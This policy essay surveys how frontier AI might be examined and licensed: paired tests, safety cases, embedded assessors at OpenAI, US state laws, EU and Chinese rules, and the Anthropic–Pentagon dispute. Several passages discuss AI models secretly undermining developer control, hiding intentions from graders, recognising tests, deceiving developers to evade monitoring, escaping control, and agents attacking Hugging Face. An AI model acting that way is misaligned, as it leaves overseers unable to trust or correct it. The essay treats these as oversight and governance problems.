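A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two independent tests each catch 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly block 10 percent of safe ones. Using both would cut the share of dangerous models missed from 20 percent to 4 percent, but raise the share of safe models blocked to 19 percent. If the same models can detect both tests, the second adds much less. Examiners therefore have good reason to combine tests of the model with evidence from company records, such as logs of how the model behaved when staff used it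 for ordinary work.

All of these percentages are made up. Nobody knows how many frontier models are dangerous, and "dangerous" is a matter of degree. The detection rate would be easier to estimate, because researchers could train some models to misbehave and see how many an examiner caught. But those models might be easier to catch than one that had learned during ordinary training to hide its behaviour.

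There are also few frontier models. If developers submitted 20 a year, the better test would let a dangerous one through about once every five years, and the weaker test about once every 20 months. An authority could go several years without an accident and still not know whether it was using the better test or the weaker one.

### Safety cases

A safety case lets an examiner weigh different kinds of evidence together. The developer starts with a general claim, such as that a model is safe enough to use inside the company, then divides it into narrower claims and gives evidence for each. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

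Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, which the two announced in November 2026, shows what the narrower claims might look like. Apollo is to assess whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or over their successors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will examine:

- Training did not reward the model for undermining control.
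- Strong tests do not provoke the model into doing so.
- The model has not tried it while staff were using it.
- If the model planned it, people could detect the plan in its reasoning.

Only the claim about strong tests resembles an ordinary examination. The claims about training and internal use depend on company records. To check the claim about internal use, an examiner has to test the monitoring system as well as the model. An examiner with access only to the finished model could not properly check most of this argument.

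OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make the arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. New abilities keep emerging as models become more capable.

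The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises guidelines under which developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and should review their training data partly by hand. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and stop when recognition passes a set level. The software that grades a model during training should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might then learn to hide its intentions. Developers should keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, and have a monitoring system that can call a member of staff and pause a run automatically.

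An inspector could check some of these practices without settling any scientific dispute, for example by testing whether records can be altered or by setting off an alarm to see whether the run stops. In August OpenAI said it had designed its monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and an inspector could verify that too. It is much harder to judge whether the alarm would respond to the right behaviour, or what level of test recognition is too high.

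The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers models that the company has released, and applies to internal use only in some cases where a model might evade oversight. By November OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. An inspector would have to check that these rules together covered every stage.

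The developer also writes the safety case, so it chooses which claims to make and can leave out awkward evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* noted in 2024 that the methods were at an early stage and best practice did not yet exist. An authority that accepted a well-written case without checking the evidence would mostly be testing how well the developer could argue.

### Outside auditors

Carnegie's report on California's frontier AI law argues that companies know most about their models, so governments should let them design their own precautions but check that they work. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach can produce evidence for later rules without committing governments too early to rules that may fail. They also acknowledge that California needs stronger outside assessment and must ensure that companies report enough about serious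 incidents. Without incident reports, an authority cannot compare what a company predicted with what later happened. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are also optimistic that outsiders can verify and audit the development process.

The outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 are an early trial. It chose four organisations:

| Assessor | Main task | Length or scope |
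|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly undermine control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

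Besides the finished model, embedded assessors may have access to source code, training data, monitoring records and staff, depending on the task. For example, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI to examine how well the company's tests capture deception and manipulation, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

But OpenAI keeps considerable control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can often approve a team's members and choose which employees they speak to. Sam Altman had promised in September that assessors would have the same kind of access as employees, and Mowshowitz argues that these terms fall well short of that. He also points out that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which would be the main purpose of a hospital inspection.

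Publication terms also affect what examiners can report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had to approve its report. The requirement did not lead METR to change its conclusions, but METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

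Assessors who want more work from a company also have a reason not to offend it. The FAA had a similar problem when it let Boeing's employees check Boeing's aircraft. A licensing authority could reduce the conflict by choosing the assessors itself and paying them from a fee charged to all developers. It could also require developers to give assessors access as a condition of the licence. California has passed rules on auditors' independence, but they do not require any developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

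Independent auditors would still need a standard to apply. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, provides for outside assessment but does not specify what assessors must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. OpenAI has published its own priorities and principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle is to give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a long delay could keep the public from learning about a danger in a system already in use.

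Auditors may also have more evidence than they can read. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI gave them six days on site. They had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident. An authority that inspected several developers year-round would need far more people, and would probably still have to use AI to decide which records to read.

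## Registration, disclosure and audit laws, 2025 and 2026

The three American states that passed frontier AI laws in 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois, require the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires them to hire an outside auditor. None of the three states created an authority to approve models.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and commissioned a report on what to do instead. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans, take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties and keep the ability to shut their models down. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while bills that matched what companies already did became law.

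### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) mainly addresses catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

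A large frontier developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to release a model, and then follow that framework
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model, with a summary of the risk assessment
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months
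- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter report on each model. But the act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. Safety staff can sue a company that punishes them for reporting a danger, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

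SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack.

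California does not require developers to register or get anyone's consent. A company can train a model without telling the state and release it as soon as it has published the required report. If its risk assessment finds serious risks, it must publish a summary of the results, but it may still release the model unless its own framework forbids it.

The report on each model must also list any general restrictions on how customers may use the model. SB 53 does not prescribe those restrictions, so a company can forbid or allow weapons work. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with the federal government.

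### New York's registration portal

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses California's thresholds and requires a similar framework, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident.

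New York also requires large frontier developers to register. The amending bill, printed in January as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), forbids them to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They must also pay a share of the regulator's costs.

That prohibition imposes registration in the ordinary sense, although it is worded like a licensing law. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives the regulator no ground for rejecting one that is complete and truthful. Nineteenth-century medical "registration" laws were stricter, because most of them required a diploma.

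The state opened its registration portal in November 2026. The Paypers reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must use it by January 1. Under the January text, the regulator can fine a company $1,000 for each day it does not file, after notice and a hearing, and collect its unpaid share of the costs. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

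The attorney general might seek more, because the bill allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a large developer fails to transmit a required document, and a disclosure statement is arguably one. Because the bill words the rule as a prohibition, the state could also ask a court to stop an unregistered company from operating, though the bill does not mention that remedy. A state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work. Large developers will probably register anyway, since it costs them little and the state will publish a list of those that have.

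The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will run the system. A research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Reviewers may conclude that a framework is poor, but the January text does not let them block a release. DIGIT can write rules to implement the act and may add reporting or publication requirements, but it would have trouble using that power to require advance approval.

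### Illinois adds a yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). New York's bill originally had an audit requirement, but legislators removed it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

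The auditor examines whether a large developer has complied with its safety framework. National Law Review reports that the full report goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, while the public gets a redacted summary. None of the duties it lists requires a developer to wait for approval before training or releasing a model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
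|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years | Yearly disclosure statement from January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
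| Consent before training or release | None | None | None |

National Law Review gives 2028 as the start date for Illinois's whistleblower protections, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027. The law firm thinks the three laws are similar enough to set a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate in all three states.

### Whether to regulate the company or the model

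All three laws combine a threshold for the model with a threshold for the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use only a company threshold, such as a set amount of annual spending on AI research or computing. American law already regulates banks and insurers in a similar way, partly because their risky products change quickly.

One problem with compute thresholds is that training compute is getting harder to count. Pre-training once used about 99 percent of it. By 2025, industry observers thought post-training might use 10 to 20 percent, and many expected that share to grow. A developer may also restart a failed run, or use one model to generate training data for another, and a statute has to specify whether that computing counts. California and New York include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total but do not mention the computing used to generate training data. States could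 set different counting rules, and developers could design their training to stay just below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks come from how a company operates. Someone might steal its research secrets, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Other risks may first appear while a model is in training, when they are hardest to measure. A rule that applied only to models already shown to be dangerous would not cover that stage.

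The state laws follow this reasoning only in part. The framework they require covers a company's frontier models, so a large developer could leave out a small but capable model like o1-mini. The revenue threshold also excludes a company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has not yet sold anything. A test based on spending could cover both cases.

A test based on size would miss a small company that develops a dangerous capability cheaply. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that another law might then be needed. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the thresholds every year. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check this.

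### Private certificates and protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball has also proposed a voluntary scheme, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), under which governments would authorise private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The government would oversee the certifying bodies and could withdraw their authorisation.

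This is certification, since a developer without a certificate could still train and release models. The number of volunteers would depend on how much developers fear being sued. A start-up with few assets might not bother, although its models could be as dangerous as any other developer's. The certifying bodies would compete for customers, which might tempt them to lower their standards. If a certifier made a mistake, people harmed by misuse could lose their claim against the developer.

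California's SB 813 was originally close to Ball's idea. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025) summarises a version under which private organisations would certify AI systems, and the certificate might help protect a developer in court. By the summer of 2026 the bill dealt with safety standards and a new state commission, according to its title in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

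The act that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 has neither the commission nor the legal protection. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers can operate without hiring one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence but not conclusive. A developer therefore gains a somewhat better defence but no immunity, which is a much weaker reason to volunteer than Ball had in mind.

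A companion law, whose final text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone must register before offering, selling or conducting AI audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must describe their services and methods but do not have to pass an examination, so entry works like registration. Discipline is more like that of a licensed occupation, because the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem.

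Designation under SB 813, by contrast, is a certificate, because an auditor can work without it. California will require auditors to register before it requires AI developers to do so. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements.

### Stronger powers in Europe and China

CSIS found that the EU regulates more models and more kinds of harm than any American state. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Commission can also apply the same rules to smaller models it designates. The developer must then assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as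 the dangers covered by the state laws.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 200 times New York's highest penalty for a single violation.

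A developer still does not need the Commission's consent to train or release a model. The arrangement resembles a notice-of-intent permit. Like a licence, it gives regulators little control over a model whose weights are already public.

China comes closer to requiring a licence. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept the filing before launching a chatbot to the public.

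Chinese technical guidance from 2024 sets numerical pass marks. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of the ones it is supposed to answer. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, but that figure does not show how many it turned away or how many companies gave up.

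The Chinese rules exempt models that are not offered to the public, so a company needs no permission under them to train a model or use it internally. The tests concentrate on the content of a model's answers, including on politics, so passing them is weak evidence that the model cannot hack a company or escape control. The system suggests that a government can examine hundreds of AI services when it has decided exactly which outputs to prevent, but regulators of catastrophic risk do not yet have such a clear standard.

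### Whether disclosure is enough

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as a very light-touch approach that relies on transparency. Leading developers had already published safety frameworks, but a company that broke its own framework faced little risk of a state penalty. California and New York now penalise large developers that fail to follow their frameworks or make misleading statements about them. Officials do not have to decide which precautions are good enough, which experts still disagree about.

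Disclosure can also produce evidence for later laws, and employees can report what a company leaves out. Ball and Ramakrishnan think reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the main task of frontier regulation for now. None of the three laws makes a developer wait for official approval before a release, so being wrong about the need for regulation would do fairly little harm. But this is mostly an argument that disclosure is enough for now, and even supporters of SB 53 saw it as a first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

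*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. The developer writes the framework that the state enforces, and can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. ARI contends that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its safety commitments over the past two years.

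The penalties may discourage ambitious commitments, because a specific promise, such as to stop training when a model reaches a certain capability, is easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate measures." New York's text reduces this problem slightly by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. The Illinois audit does not solve it, because an auditor can truthfully report that a company complied with a weak framework.

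ARI's objection holds for the three state laws but not for all law. The EU requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can order them to do more. American courts can decide after an accident whether a developer took reasonable care, and the RAISE Act expressly preserves other legal duties. But a lawsuit comes too late to protect the victims of a catastrophe, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

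ARI wants binding standards set by a government authority, an evaluation that models must pass before the public can use them, and a fair procedure for stopping a dangerous release. Together these would amount to approval regulation. New York already has part of the legal structure for this, since it forbids large developers to operate without a current filing. If the legislature let DIGIT refuse a filing over inadequate safety practices, the registration requirement would become a licence.

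## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over refused uses, 2026

California's SB 53 leaves developers free to forbid or allow military uses of their models. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to take that choice away from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Pentagon was a customer that wanted different terms, and no licence was involved. When Anthropic refused the terms, the government threatened to compel it and then excluded it from military supply. Two federal courts reviewed the exclusion and reached different results.

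### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a more permissive policy than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

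The Pentagon had worked under these restrictions without calling them a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

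Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for refusing each use. He thought Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given what a mistake could do. On surveillance, he mainly argued that AI allowed kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. His argument about weapons is a manufacturer's warning about its product, and it should weaken as models improve. A supplier is less obviously qualified to decide what the law should forbid, which is largely the subject of his argument about surveillance. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

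### The ultimatum and the designations

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

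The two threats are hard to reconcile because the designation implies that a company's product is too risky to use, while invoking the Act would imply that the product is essential.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

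Both men also expected Anthropic to keep helping the Pentagon during the phase-out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not. This was the closest the government came to ordering the company to supply anything. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so nobody had to establish whether the threat had a legal basis.

Hegseth made the formal designations on March 3, under two procurement statutes. For one of them, the Pentagon's entire analysis was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4 he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

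### What the Defense Production Act would have allowed

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Title I of the Act gives the president two powers. The priority power, which agencies use routinely, moves the government to the front of the queue for a product that a company already sells. The broader power lets the president make companies accept contracts. It also lets him allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, though Trump and Biden both used it for medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

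How far these powers reach depends on what the government demands. It could have demanded the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, or required Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the limits built into the model.

If the government wanted only a new contract, it could argue that it was asking for the same product, since the model's weights would not change. The Act also lets the president set conditions when he allocates a service. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells, and that it offers no one a version of Claude without them. The Act's regulations also let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, but neither side would have an easy case.

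A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that if Congress had meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Courts have also become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology. Federal agencies such as FEMA have long held that a company can be made to accept unfamiliar work.

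Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural statute that does not mention production, so the government would start in a stronger position under the Defense Production Act. But Anthropic would also have a First Amendment argument that does not depend on the Defense Production Act's wording. If choosing how to train a model is a form of expression, an order to remove the model's limits on weapons and surveillance might be unconstitutional.

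In practice the two demands may be hard to separate. A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them after the contract changes. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. If the Pentagon obtained Claude for all lawful uses, it might still need a different model. Anthropic would then face something like an order to build one, because it cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement.

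In August 2026 the district court described the Act only as something Hegseth had threatened to use. Neither court ruled on whether he could have used it. Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat can be enough, since a company that defies an order risks criminal penalties. Several of Anthropic's competitors had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic did not give in, and the government responded by excluding its product instead of requisitioning it.

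### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one against each designation. The statutes define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical words.

| | Section 3252 (Title 10) | Section 4713 (Title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
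| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, August 27 | Upheld by two votes to one, September 25 |

In California, Judge Lin issued an order on March 26 blocking the government's actions while the case went on, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier is not a saboteur for openly insisting on its contract terms, even stubbornly.

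The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and many other software suppliers could try the same thing. Lin concluded that Anthropic differed from them only in its public criticism. She found that officials had punished the company for protected speech without giving it a chance to respond first. They had also skipped steps the statute requires, including a real discussion of less drastic measures.

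The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The judges compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of courts managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

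In September Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. According to National Law Review, he reasoned that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports, based on Anthropic's later petition, that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Katsas accepted that Lin's finding of no hostile intent was reasonable, but thought it mattered only under the narrower statute.

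Judge Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts like sabotage and malicious tampering, the terms that come before it. Under a broader reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

Her reading makes the rest of the definition less redundant, because manipulation in the majority's sense would already include sabotage. The majority can point out that Congress wrote "adversary" into the older statute and chose broader words for the newer one. But under the majority's interpretation, every major developer manipulates its products, because each trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review adds that the definition could cover a software company merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay.

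The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas found that it acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's views, since the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating even after Amodei published articles on AI safety. Lin took the continued negotiations as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Both inferences are reasonable, but Lin's explains more. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told military suppliers to cut every commercial tie with Anthropic.

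On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor. On November 18, the Trump administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The government had also appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, which put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit's decision.

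### Refusing to buy, excluding and compelling

A government can respond to a supplier's refusal by buying from someone else, by keeping the supplier out of other companies' contracts, or by ordering it to produce. The rulings treat these very differently.

| Government action | Position after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| Stop buying from the company | Allowed, unless the purpose is to punish speech |
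| Bar contractors from using its product in their work for the Pentagon | Allowed under section 4713, but not under section 3252 on these facts |
| Bar contractors from any business with it | Unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
| Order it to supply or retrain a model | Not decided |

Lin repeatedly said that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. But she ruled against Trump's order to every agency because she found that it punished Anthropic for its speech, even though it was formally only a refusal to buy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the Pentagon's need for reliable suppliers, but accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

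Exclusion from other companies' contracts is more serious, because it affects customers who were happy with Anthropic's terms. A contractor cannot use Claude "as part of the performance of" a covered federal contract. National Law Review says it is unclear whether this includes an accounting or personnel tool that runs on Claude, so some contractors may drop Anthropic's products altogether. In the California case, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

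After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer can still refuse a military use without committing an offence, but it may lose all the business that depends on Pentagon contracts. That works somewhat like a licence condition, and the pressure depends on how much of the developer's income comes from defence. Anthropic could afford to refuse, and the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A small company that sold mainly to military contractors would probably have had to accept the terms or close. The government's separate export controls on Anthropic's models raise a different question, because they restrict whom a company may supply.

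### Whether supporters of regulation contradicted themselves

Many people who had called for AI regulation took Anthropic's side. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused them of hypocrisy, writing that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it.

Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who had argued for years for government oversight of frontier AI, replied in March 2026 that the charge of hypocrisy reduces many separate questions to a single scale from less government control to more. Someone can believe that a fire chief should have the power to close streets and still object if the chief closes them to collect bribes. Wiblin admitted that people sometimes support a process and dislike its result, as when a city that ought to control its own zoning blocks all new housing. He thought weighing the two was clear thinking rather than hypocrisy.

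Wiblin's fire chief misuses a power he ought to have. The medical cases support a stronger reply, because they separate the power to examine doctors from the power to make them treat people. The Indiana Supreme Court held in *Hurley* that a law for examining doctors did not oblige them to treat anyone. Someone can want the state to examine doctors without wanting it to assign them patients, and can likewise want a regulator to test models before release without wanting the Pentagon to decide what their makers must allow. This reply works even for someone who thinks the Pentagon's purposes were good, whereas Wiblin's depends partly on disapproving of them.

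The distinction between licensing developers and ordering them to build particular systems does not fully answer Andreessen's point. A future administration could try to make "all lawful uses" a condition of a licence. Anyone who wants to give a regulator broad discretion should consider how Hegseth would have used it. Supporters of licensing can address this concern by asking for a statute that limits licence conditions to safety. The distinction also does not help someone who would let the state order companies to build safety tools but not military ones. That person has to argue about the purpose of the order, as Wiblin does.

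Hegseth's threat to use Title I of the Defense Production Act was also inconsistent with earlier Republican objections. President Biden had used a different part of the Act to make developers report on their training and safety tests, and Republicans called this overreach, as Rozenshtein notes. Title I is much more coercive. Reporting helps a government check what a company is doing, but Title I would have let the government dictate what the company supplied.

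### Whether a supplier may set terms for an elected government

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, objected on democratic grounds, asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. He argued that even a term as innocuous as a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and that a supplier with a say in those decisions is making government policy.

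Wiblin thought this might be a reasonable ground for ending the contract and finding an easier supplier, but he denied that it justified punishing Anthropic, because in a democracy people can turn down work they oppose. He also pointed out that Anthropic's contract did not let it cut the military off suddenly, and that the government had since accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI. A YouGov/Economist poll found Americans nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' restrictions on military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. This is evidence against the claim that the public sided with the Pentagon, but it does not settle who should write the rules.

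The medical distinction answers only part of Luckey's objection. It explains why voters can control the armed forces without being able to conscript a particular company, just as a state can regulate medicine without forcing Dr Eddingfield to treat a patient. But Eddingfield refused the work entirely. *Hurley* does not cover a company like Anthropic, which wanted to keep the contract and limit what the customer did with the product.

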